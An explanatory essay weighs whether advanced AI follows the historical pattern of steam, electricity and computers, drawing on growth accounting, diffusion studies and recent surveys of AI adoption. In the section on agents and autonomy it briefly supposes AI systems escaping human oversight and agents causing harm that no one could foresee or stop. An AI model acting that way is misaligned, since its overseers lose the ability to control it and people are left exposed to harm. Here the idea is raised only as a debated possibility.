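# Is Advanced AI a Typical General-Purpose Technology or a Break from the Historical Pattern?

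## What a general-purpose technology is and what would count as a break

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and computers are the standard examples. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the idea its usual form in a 1995 paper, in which they tried to explain why whole eras of growth seem to depend on a few inventions. Many economists now add artificial intelligence to the list. If they are right, history is a rough guide to what comes next: the earlier technologies spread slowly, needed heavy spending before they produced returns, and divided their gains unevenly. Other researchers think AI will not follow this pattern, because it differs from a steam engine in ways that affect those outcomes.

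### The loop inside the definition

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three conditions are wide use, continued improvement and further inventions in the sectors that use the technology. The third matters most. It holds when improving the technology makes invention in those sectors more productive, and those inventions in turn make the technology more worth improving. In *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat this two-way loop as what separates a general-purpose technology from one that is merely useful.

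If electric motors become smaller and cheaper, a machine-tool maker can build a lathe with its own motor, where older lathes drew their power by belt from a shaft running the length of the factory. That lathe would not have been worth designing while motors were bulky and expensive. Once factories want it, motor makers sell more motors and have more reason to improve them, and they can use the better lathes to cut motor parts. Motors then become cheaper again, which leads to another round of new tools.

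In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the makers of a general-purpose technology choose its quality, z, and each sector that uses it chooses how far to develop its own products, T. The model assumes that ∂²π/∂z∂T > 0, where π is the user sector's profit, so an extra step in T earns more when z is higher. Neither side gets the full benefit of its own work. For example, motor makers get only part of the profit from a better lathe, and lathe makers earn nothing from the extra demand they create for motors. As a result, each side innovates less than would be best for both, and each has a reason to wait for the other. The technology can therefore spread slowly for economic reasons, even if managers don't resist it.

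### AI passes the test, and so did electricity

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, meets the three conditions fairly comfortably. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) reports rising use among firms and workers, though the surveys it compares disagree widely about the level. As evidence of improvement, it cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. It also compares prices for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation. A $349 processor delivered 0.3 teraflops (trillions of calculations per second) in 2007, and a $299 one delivered 15.1 in 2024, so the price per teraflop fell nearly sixtyfold.

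They cite programming assistants, software for controlling robots and systems that handle medical paperwork as inventions in the user sectors. The loop seems to run here too. Software that works through long tasks processes the same text repeatedly, so how much of it firms can afford depends more on the cost of running a model than on the cost of training it. That gives chip designers a reason to cut running costs, and Nvidia's 2024 design roughly quadrupled the text a processor could generate for about the same power. Lower running costs in turn make longer tasks affordable.

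Baily and colleagues call all this "suggestive evidence" that generative AI qualifies. OECD economists reached much the same conclusion in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* and warned that the productivity gains may take time. Agrawal and colleagues were more careful, assuming that AI qualifies but leaving the question open in a footnote.

Even if AI qualifies as a general-purpose technology, that can't show whether it will behave as electricity and computers did or depart from them, since they qualify too. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, define the category by technological features, such as having no close substitutes and starting out crude, and deliberately leave out effects on growth. They point out that a productivity slowdown or a later surge was inevitable only in the early formal models, which economists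 had designed to produce that result. A technology could therefore meet every condition whether it took five years or fifty to transform the economy.

Some economic historians doubt that the label explains much. Alexander Field objected in 2011 that a single-purpose machine such as the cotton gin may have done a great deal for total factor productivity (the output growth left after counting growth in labour and capital), while a "general-purpose" novelty such as the felt-tipped pen did very little. Nuvolari's *Understanding successive industrial revolutions* takes up Field's complaint and notes that the list of supposed cases has grown to include the water wheel, mass production and even chemical engineering. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails their test because it has plenty of close substitutes. They add that fuzzy edges are normal in economics, where people still talk about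 monopolies even though the number of sellers varies from market to market. On their account, the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but no single date marks the change.

That reply seems good enough as a defence of the category, but it does less to answer another of Nuvolari's complaints, about dating. The low-pressure steam engines of Newcomen and Watt and the high-pressure engines of the nineteenth century rested on different engineering knowledge, and high-pressure engines spread at different times in mines, factories and ships. "The diffusion of steam" therefore has no single starting point. AI has the same problem. Its spread can look slow or very fast depending on whether it is dated from the first AI programs of the 1950s, the advances in image recognition of 2012, or the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

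### The continuity view and the break view

The continuity view is that AI will follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies. Organisations, laws and skills change slowly, and on this view they limit how quickly new capabilities affect the economy, however fast the capabilities grow. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

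The break view is that AI will depart from that pattern in speed, in its effect on labour or in how people can govern it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* defends this view. Supporters of the view expect AI to become far more capable than any earlier tool, and many expect recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI does the research that makes better AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) contrasts such AI with cars, which changed the world but never rebuilt themselves into something else.

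The two camps are closer on this last point than their labels suggest. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the continuity view "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. The camps still disagree about how likely recursive self-improvement is and how much it would change outside the laboratory if it happened.

### Important, fast, different in kind

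The claims that AI is important, that it is fast, and that it is different in kind need separate evidence, but people who argue for a break often treat them as one. Importance alone does not show a break, since electricity was enormously important and helped to set the historical pattern.

*Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) runs together claims about kind, speed and size. It likens AI to written language because both extend mental work, whereas steam extended muscle. It adds that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and concludes that the change may be as pivotal as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. But writing is an odd comparison for an argument about speed, since it spread over centuries, as Makrehchi (2025) notes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*. The paper's mathematical model has a similar gap. In it, a revolution happens when η_C^α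 · η_E^γ ≥ τ, where η_C and η_E are the factors by which AI multiplies a person's mental capacity and effort, the exponents α and γ set how much each counts towards output, and τ is a threshold. This condition tests the size of the gain, not whether the technology differs in kind, so a good enough pocket calculator would meet it.

Sorting the claims this way resolves much of the disagreement. Both sides agree that AI is important. Narayanan says that "normal" was never meant to put AI beside a hammer or a toothbrush, and compares its scale to that of the industrial revolution. Both sides also largely agree that the systems are improving fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. The two sides still disagree about whether the effects will also be fast, and whether AI is different in kind. The feature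 people most often cite as a difference in kind is autonomy.

### Agents and autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, without a person approving each step. Baily and colleagues contrast agents, which work out a strategy towards a broad goal and adjust it along the way, with tool-based AI, which only responds to carefully worded requests. Earlier programming assistants, for example, suggested a line of code for the programmer to accept or reject, while agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code read and change the files and run the tests.

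Autonomy is the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human direction. A thermostat has a little autonomy. It acts without supervision but can only switch the heating on or off. An AI agent told to fix a bug has more, because it chooses which files to open, what to change and when to stop, though a person still chose the bug.

In *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (2024), OECD economists treat AI as a potential general-purpose technology but single out its "unique capacity for autonomy and self-improvement". Self-improvement may not be unique to AI. Bekar and colleagues give computers that help to design better chips as an ordinary example of how a general-purpose technology evolves. But engineers were involved in that process, and the break view requires self-improvement that happens mostly without people. Makrehchi's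 test for self-improvement accordingly requires evidence that systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight.

The same point applies outside the laboratory. People had to work out what to do with steam engines and computers, and the time this took accounts for much of the delay in the historical record. A sufficiently autonomous agent could work out some of its own uses. It could also do some of the work the technology was meant to help people with, and cause some of the harm, without anyone directing it at the time.

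Some writers dispute this picture. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that talk of autonomous entities escaping human oversight is one of the "broken metaphors" of AI that misdirect public concern and derail lawmaking. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Both views are compatible with the existence of AI agents, because how long a system works alone is a separate question from whether anyone can stop it. An agent can edit files unattended all afternoon while its owner can still shut it off.

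### What would fit the pattern and what would break it

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of people, firms or countries. Researchers measure it by the share of the population that uses the technology or by intensity, meaning how much those users rely on it. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to get from first use to heavy use. AI would fit this pattern if many people try it early but heavy use across most kinds of work takes decades. Heavy use in most firms within a few years, including for high-stakes decisions, would break the pattern. ChatGPT's 100 million users don't show which is happening, because they already had phones, browsers and internet connections, and trying a chatbot cost them almost nothing. Makrehchi proposes a different test, in which AI continues the historical pattern if labour markets, schools and the law adapt within years,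 and is likely a break if change overwhelms them within months, though many plausible outcomes fall between the two.

Complementary investment is the spending on equipment, skills, software and reorganisation that a technology needs before it yields gains, and it can be large. Agrawal and colleagues describe research on American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Six years later, hospitals in areas with few health-technology workers still had substantially higher costs and little benefit. AI would fit the pattern if firms that retrain and reorganise pull ahead while the rest gain little or even lose at first. It would break the pattern if gains came without reorganisation, or if AI agents did the reorganising, so that a firm with no expertise did as well as one with plenty.

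Early gains from general-purpose technologies have always been hard to see, and *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) gives this as one reason for optimism about AI. But a disappointing technology would also produce weak productivity figures. Only a later payoff, larger in the firms that invested in the technology, could distinguish the two cases.

A common measure of how gains are distributed is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. In the historical pattern, a new technology destroys some occupations and creates others, and pay eventually rises with output. AI would break this pattern if output grew fast during a long fall in the labour share, with AI taking on the new kinds of work as well as the old. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI as "synthetic labor", which firms can own like machinery but which does the tasks of employees. If firms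 can copy such labour cheaply, income that used to go to wages could go to owners. A falling labour share alone would not prove that AI was the cause, since trade and workers' bargaining power also affect it. The fall would have to be steepest where AI had taken over the work.

Governance, finally, covers the rules and institutions that limit a technology's harms. Thompson's examples of the normal course are American meatpacking and coal mining, where a dangerous early period came before effective regulation. AI would fit this pattern if audits, liability and safety standards reduced its harms after a lag. Most such rules assume that a maker or operator can roughly foresee what a machine will do and withdraw it when it goes wrong. Agents that caused serious harm in ways no responsible person could foresee or stop would undercut that assumption. Harm that kept growing faster than oversight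 after regulators had acted would be strong evidence of a break, but a run of early accidents would not be enough, because these are part of the historical pattern.

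## How steam, electricity and computers spread and when they paid off

Proponents of the continuity view point to the long delay between the first use of earlier technologies and their payoff. Economic historians have measured that delay for steam, electricity and computers, and have a fair idea of what caused it in each case. The causes differed, and for AI they matter more than the length of the delay. A delay caused by crude engines may have no counterpart in software, but one caused by factories built around the old technology probably does.

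### What steam added to British growth

Growth accounting is the usual tool for this kind of measurement. It splits growth in output per worker into parts. Workers produce more partly because they have more equipment, and an economist sizes that part by multiplying the growth in equipment per worker by the share of national income that goes to the equipment's owners. The share works as a weight because, in a competitive economy, an input should earn roughly what it adds to output. Suppose output per worker grows by 2% in a year, equipment per worker grows by 3%, and owners of equipment receive a third of all income. Extra equipment then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth. The other point is growth in total factor productivity, which takes in better methods and better machines but also any errors in the data. In symbols,

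Δ(Y/L)/(Y/L) = s_K · Δ(K/L)/(K/L) + ΔA/A

where Y is output, L labour, K equipment and other capital, s_K the share of income that capital receives, and A total factor productivity.

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied the method to Britain between 1760 and 1910. To isolate steam, Crafts treated steam equipment as a separate kind of capital with its own small income share, then added the gain from steam power itself becoming cheaper. Take stationary engines, the kind that drove mills and pumps, between 1870 and 1910. Horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and the engines earned about 2.2% of national income, so extra engines added 3.9 × 0.022, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. Meanwhile the yearly cost of one horsepower, at constant prices, fell from £7.9 to £4.0. Across the 9.66 million horsepower in use, that £3.9 saving comes to £37.7 million, or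 1.84% of GDP, which is about 0.05 points a year when spread over forty years. Stationary engines therefore added about 0.14 points a year. Crafts did the same for railways and steamships, with these results in percentage points a year:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
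| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth for the next sixty years. By Crafts's national figures, its contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, at roughly a third of all growth in output per worker. More than half of that peak came from railways, which also needed cheap iron and a great deal of digging, so crediting all of it to steam overstates its contribution. Crafts gives the delay between patent and peak as about 80 years in the body of the paper and about 100 in the abstract, which correspond to the start and end of the peak period.

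The main reason for the delay was that early engines were expensive to run. Before Watt, engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Watt's burned 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century burned 5, and the best engines of the early twentieth burned 2. For many jobs a water wheel was cheaper, and steam only matched water in 1830, when Britain had 165,000 horsepower of each. Engineers in Cornwall used high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal there was expensive. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and needed steady power, so they had little reason to copy the Cornish design until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. The yearly cost of a horsepower in a Manchester mill was £20.4 in both 1800 and 1830, but fell to £8 by 1870.

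Steamships had the same problem. One crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but ships then had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo. Even in 1870, steam voyages of more than about 3,500 miles were unprofitable. Crafts attributes the long delay to the time people needed to understand what steam could do when science was still primitive.

If that explanation is right, this is the kind of delay that people who see AI as a break from the historical pattern have most reason to dismiss. The price of steam power fell about fivefold between 1830 and 1910. The price of AI computation fell nearly sixtyfold in 17 years, according to Baily and colleagues' comparison of graphics processors. Crafts notes that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

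Growth accounting measures how much steam contributed to growth, not how much slower Britain would have grown without it. Robert Fogel, who wrote the classic study of American railways, argued that only the efficiency gains should count, because investors would otherwise have put their money into something else at a similar return. Counting only those gains lowers the figure for 1850–70 from 0.41 to 0.21. The accounts also omit spillovers, such as the gains from factories clustering in cities once better engines gave them smooth power. Crafts thinks these were larger after 1850, so including them would make the late peak sharper. The estimates also depend on what counts as steam. The 2003 working-paper version of the article left out steamships and put the contribution after 1870 at 0.21, compared with 0.31 in the published table. None of these changes has much effect on the estimates for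 the period before 1830.

The length of the delay is less certain than its existence. Nuvolari's complaint about dating applies to the 80-year figure, which is counted from Watt's patent. Counting from 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built a working engine, gives roughly 140 years. Counting from the Lancashire boiler of the 1840s gives one or two decades, which is not a striking delay.

### Rebuilding the factory around the electric motor

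The electric motor worked well long before it made factories much more productive. Paul David's 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator) made this the standard example of a delayed payoff. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) covers the engineering history, drawing on trade journals and technical meetings of the time.

A typical American factory of 1880 had one steam engine or water wheel. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was working, and turning them used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. A breakdown could stop a floor or the whole factory, and the holes that let belts pass between floors also let fires spread.

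Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling power. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the factory floor unchanged. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This made sense because it let the mill use cheap water power from a dam upriver, and the owners already knew how to work with shafts and belts.

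In the 1890s some manufacturers moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant at Schenectady had 43 motors spread over perhaps 40 departments. A manager could stop one department without stopping the others, or run one at night. Architects could put workshops in wings at right angles to the main building. Shafts and belts had made this layout awkward. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so this saved less than 1% of total costs.

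Unit drive put a motor on every machine and eliminated the shafts. It usually cost more to install than group drive. Machines in a group rarely need full power at the same moment, so one shared motor can be fairly small, whereas each separate motor must meet its own machine's maximum demand. The separate motors' combined capacity was often five to seven times that of the shared motor. But unit drive gave manufacturers freedom over the layout, so they could arrange machines in the order of the work. With the belts gone, overhead cranes could move materials anywhere in the building, and the light was better. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same floor area.

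In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summed up reports from manufacturers who had switched to electric driving. They often reported increases in output of 20 or 30%, or even more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed electric drives even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts. These sources had already chosen electricity, and some of the engineers sold it, so their figures are probably at the high end of the range. Still, they agree that the gain came from higher output, not from savings on power.

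The spread of the motor itself is easier to follow. An earlier report by Devine, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, gives the horsepower that drove factory machinery, by source, from which these shares follow:

| Year | Electric motors | Steam engines | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 21% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 13% |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 7% |
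| 1919 | 53% | 39% | 3% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | 1% |
| 1939 | 86% | 8% | 1% |

These shares measure installed capacity, which counts a motor turning an old line shaft the same as one bolted to a lathe. Unit drive also inflates the later figures because it needs much more motor capacity for the same work. In 1909 manufacturers still generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity on site, increasingly with their own steam engines. Nobody collected figures on how factories distributed their power. Devine infers that unit drive became the main method only after the First World War. One piece of evidence is that engineers were still defending group drive in print in 1926.

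Electricity's productivity gains in American manufacturing came in the 1920s. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, total factor productivity in the sector grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few industries can't explain the increase. Industries that electrified more also got more output from their capital, and that link grew stronger during the decade.

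David and Wright attribute the forty-year delay in electrifying factories mainly to old factories that still worked. An owner would lose money by scrapping a serviceable building full of shafts, so full electrification had to wait for new buildings, and the 1920s were a good time to build. Electricity also had to become cheap. Until about 1914 many firms would have needed their own generators to electrify, but between 1914 and 1917 the real price of power from the big regional utilities fell considerably.

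Machine tools had to change as well. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only about 30% of their models to take a motor, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Some manufacturers also needed help. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend them motors and do the engineering work for free, because a firm that simply plugged in a motor might gain nothing.

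Electricity was not the only cause of the productivity boom. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, Congress then restricted it, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. Henry Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading in the same years. David and Wright think these changes and the new factory layouts reinforced one another. This is plausible, but it makes the effect of electric motors hard to isolate from the productivity figures alone.

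Britain built its national grid late, mostly between 1929 and 1933, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War, and every manufacturing group needed less capital per unit of output. So the gains from electrification were not limited to America, and a country that adopted the technology later could move faster because others had already made the mistakes. But Britain's improvement was much smaller than America's, despite similar electrification. David and Wright suggest that American firms could draw on more high-school graduates and on managers with longer experience of coping with high wages.

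Devine notes that American factories kept the same shafts and belts when they switched from water wheels to steam engines, and needed nothing like the reorganisation that came with electrification. Not every new power source therefore required heavy complementary investment, although electrification and some other technologies did.

### Computers and Solow's remark

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that you could see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, spreadsheets and databases were by then appearing in every workplace, with no visible effect on output. Economists called this Solow's paradox. US productivity growth had slowed sharply in the 1970s, just as firms were buying computers in large numbers.

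David's essay on the dynamo was a reply to the productivity paradox. An observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about electric motors, which then drove about 5% of factory machinery. David and Wright later compared the spread of the two technologies. Office and computing machinery supplied about 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and computers' share had reached about 18% by 1992. They estimated that computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through American factories at the start of the century, so it was too early to be disappointed by computers' effect on productivity.

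*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) applies the same accounting method to steam, electricity and computers, and concludes that the contribution of computers was already relatively large before 1995. Between 1974 and 1990, computing and communications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American growth in output per hour, more than steam added in Britain in any period. For Crafts, the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon. The comparison slightly overstates the contribution of computers because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which makes investment in computers look larger. Crafts estimates that this adds only about 0.1 percentage points a year to each of the two parts of the contribution.

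Then the surge arrived. These are Crafts's figures for the US economy outside farming, in percentage points a year, based on estimates by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel:

| | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |
| From firms having more computing equipment | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| From efficiency gains in making that equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
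| From efficiency gains elsewhere in the economy | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The rows for computing equipment rise by 0.92 points between the early and late 1990s, and output per hour rises by 0.89, so in an accounting sense computers explain the whole acceleration. But the last row doesn't fit the dynamo story well. Efficiency gains outside the computer industry dipped slightly, when they should have jumped if firms were finally reorganising around computers as factories had around motors. A good part of the early surge came from making better chips and buying lots of them. The surge lasted until about 2004, though, and the figures stop in 2001, so gains from reorganisation may have come after the period the table covers.

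Studies of individual firms give the dynamo story better support. *Beyond Computation*, a 2000 article by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, reviewed these studies. Firms that bought computers and also changed how they worked, for example by letting front-line teams make more decisions, gained a good deal more than firms that only bought computers. One case resembles the accounts in Devine's journals. A maker of medical products installed flexible, computer-controlled machinery but saw little benefit because workers still avoided stopping machines to change products, a rule that had served them well on the old equipment. Management eventually moved the new machines to a fresh site with hand-picked young employees who had never learned the old habits, and productivity rose sharply. Well-run firms are probably more likely to reorganise and more productive anyway, so the comparison between firms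 overstates the effect of reorganising. Economists now call the pattern of early costs and later gains the productivity J-curve.

New companies also start afresh. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, found that American firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later had 42% of payroll jobs by 1998, while jobs at firms that already existed in 1978 fell by about 5.7 million. This would fit with computers having paid off through new firms, much as electric utilities found it easier to sell unit drive to people building new plants. But young firms gain a large share of jobs in most twenty-year periods, so without a similar count from before computers, the figure can't show what effect computers had.

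The surge from computers was short, with US output per hour growing by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before the surge "petered out", according to *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026). Electricity's gains lasted much longer. David and Wright credit the 1920s acceleration with launching an era of high growth that ran into the 1970s. Frey expects AI to raise productivity even less than computers did, because people must check its output, which uses up the time saved. Frey also argues that the gains from computers were fairly straightforward, since a web search simply replaced a trip to the library. That is hard to reconcile with the wait of a couple of decades before the surge, or with the example of the medical-products firm.

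David and Wright were wary of forecasts drawn from the dynamo. They argue that its history can show it was too soon to dismiss computers, but not that a productivity surge must come, or when, since that depends on decisions that firms and governments haven't yet made. A surge did come, which is one success for the analogy, but its size and length were very different from those of the 1920s surge. Historians study steam, electricity and computers together because all three succeeded, which leaves out technologies that disappointed. The three cases therefore can't show how often a weak early record leads to a payoff.

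### How long technologies take to reach other countries

The evidence so far covers only three technologies and comes mostly from the country that led. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lags varied a great deal and were shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

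The 45-year figure is a model estimate. Comin and Hobijn assume that the curve of a technology's use over time has the same basic shape in every country. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and the size of the shift gives the adoption lag. A lower curve means people use the technology less even once they have it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) estimates both shifts for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Poor countries have been closing the gap in arrival times, but the gap in how intensively they use a technology after it arrives has widened.

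In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured overall use, which reflects both when a technology arrives and how intensively it is used. For a typical technology, countries' levels of use converged by about 4% a year, and convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. The researchers also found that the S-shaped curve, in which use starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, stops fitting when intensity is included. The number of users has to level off when everyone has the technology, but each user can keep using more of it, as when a house with one electric light adds air conditioning.

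Lags seem to have shortened, and someone who expects AI to spread quickly can fairly cite that. I would discount it somewhat, for one statistical reason and one practical one.

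## Surveys of how fast people and firms have taken up AI

Recent technologies appear to spread faster than old ones in cross-country data partly because the average lag leaves out the slowest countries, which haven't adopted them yet. Recent technologies, including AI, also run on equipment that people bought for earlier ones. Several teams now survey AI adoption directly, but their estimates for the same country in the same month range from under a fifth to over three-quarters.

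### How many workers use it

The main American series comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. In August 2024 they added questions about generative AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, weighted to match the national population. They have repeated them every quarter, and more than 40,000 people have answered over nine rounds. In August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, 60.8% of adults used generative AI for some purpose and 40.5% of workers used it for their jobs. Workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using it and estimated that it saved them time equal to 2.1% of all working hours.

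The work question is simply "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", so someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as someone who uses it all day. These are the percentages of workers who said yes, from Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, with the tracker's figure for the latest quarter:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
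|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | 33.3 | 31.0 |
| 2025 | 32.7 | 35.1 | 37.4 | 40.7 |
| 2026 | 43.4 | 45.2 | 40.5 | – |

After six straight rises, the figure fell by 4.7 points between May and August 2026. The tracker includes no explanation. Chance alone is unlikely to account for the fall. Each round includes about 3,500 workers, so random sampling error in the gap between two rounds should typically be about 1.2 points, a quarter of the fall. Weighting makes the real error larger, but it would have to double the error to make a fall of this size unremarkable. Summer holidays don't fit either, because use rose between the second and third quarters of 2025.

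Workers also don't seem to have given up on AI. Use for any purpose fell only from 62% to 60.8%. Time saved fell from 2.2% of hours to 2.1%, though the share of hours spent using AI fell more, from 6.3% to 5.3%. Most of the people who dropped out of the count were therefore probably light users, who could easily answer the question either way. American businesses reported rising AI use over roughly the same months.

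Surveys have shown this kind of drop before. Futurism's *Working Hands* (2025) reported on a Stanford economist's survey in which AI use at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. Over roughly the same period, the Bick, Blandin and Deming series rose by two points. When two surveys of nearly the same thing move in opposite directions, a change in who answered is a more likely cause than a change in how people work. That is also my best guess for the August 2026 drop, but it will take more survey rounds to confirm.

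The level of AI use is also uncertain. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study with Gallup in which 28% of US employees used AI at least weekly. *Does generative AI save time at work?* (FRED Blog) puts the tracker's weekly figure at 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that gap may come from timing, since the Gallup study ran over two years, and some may come from how each survey recruits people.

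### How many firms use it

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million American businesses. Every two weeks the Bureau contacts about 200,000 of them, and about 20,000 reply, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note. In September 2023 the Bureau began asking whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% at first to about 10% by October 2025.

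That wording missed many uses of AI. Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, contrasts a business whose workers need AI to make what customers pay for with one that has only automated its customer service. The old question did not count the second kind. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the share immediately jumped to 17%. Esposito and Zhang report that it had reached 24% by October 2026. Part of the rise from 10% to 24% in a year therefore came from the change of question. Under the new wording, the share rose about seven points.

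By Allen's figures, the jump in reported use was 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services. Manufacturers evidently used AI more in the office than on the production line. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% among those with four or fewer. By sector, the rate ranged from about 14% in retail to 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing.

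Firms are adopting AI at roughly the pace they expect to. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared businesses' expectations with what they reported six months later. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Their 2023 forecasts had been too high. If AI were spreading faster than managers could follow, the forecasts should have been too low.

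A second firm survey, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), found that a much higher share of firms, 69%, used AI. The researchers worked with central banks to question executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. In the American part of the survey, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the figure was 78%, while the Census figure at the time was 18%.

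Part of the difference is weighting. The Census figure gives every business equal weight, while the Atlanta figure weights each business by its number of workers, so it estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. If nine firms with ten workers each don't use AI and a tenth firm with 910 workers does, 10% of firms use AI but 91% of workers are at a firm that does. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. Allen notes that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ about 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employ 56%.

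Allen thinks the gap is probably due mainly to differences in what the surveys count and whom they sample. The Bureau's own data suggest that weighting can't be the main reason. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, recalculated the Bureau's 18% with employment weights and got 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys.

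The wording of the questions probably accounts for much of the rest. The Bureau asks one general question, whereas Yotzov and colleagues report answers by type of use, such as text generation with large language models or image creation. A finance director whose staff draft letters with a chatbot may not think of the company as using AI in a business function, but will recognise "text generation". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* similarly argues that the American question may miss a substantial share of the AI use picked up by the European Union's official survey, which lists eight AI technologies. These figures are therefore not a sound basis for ranking America against Europe.

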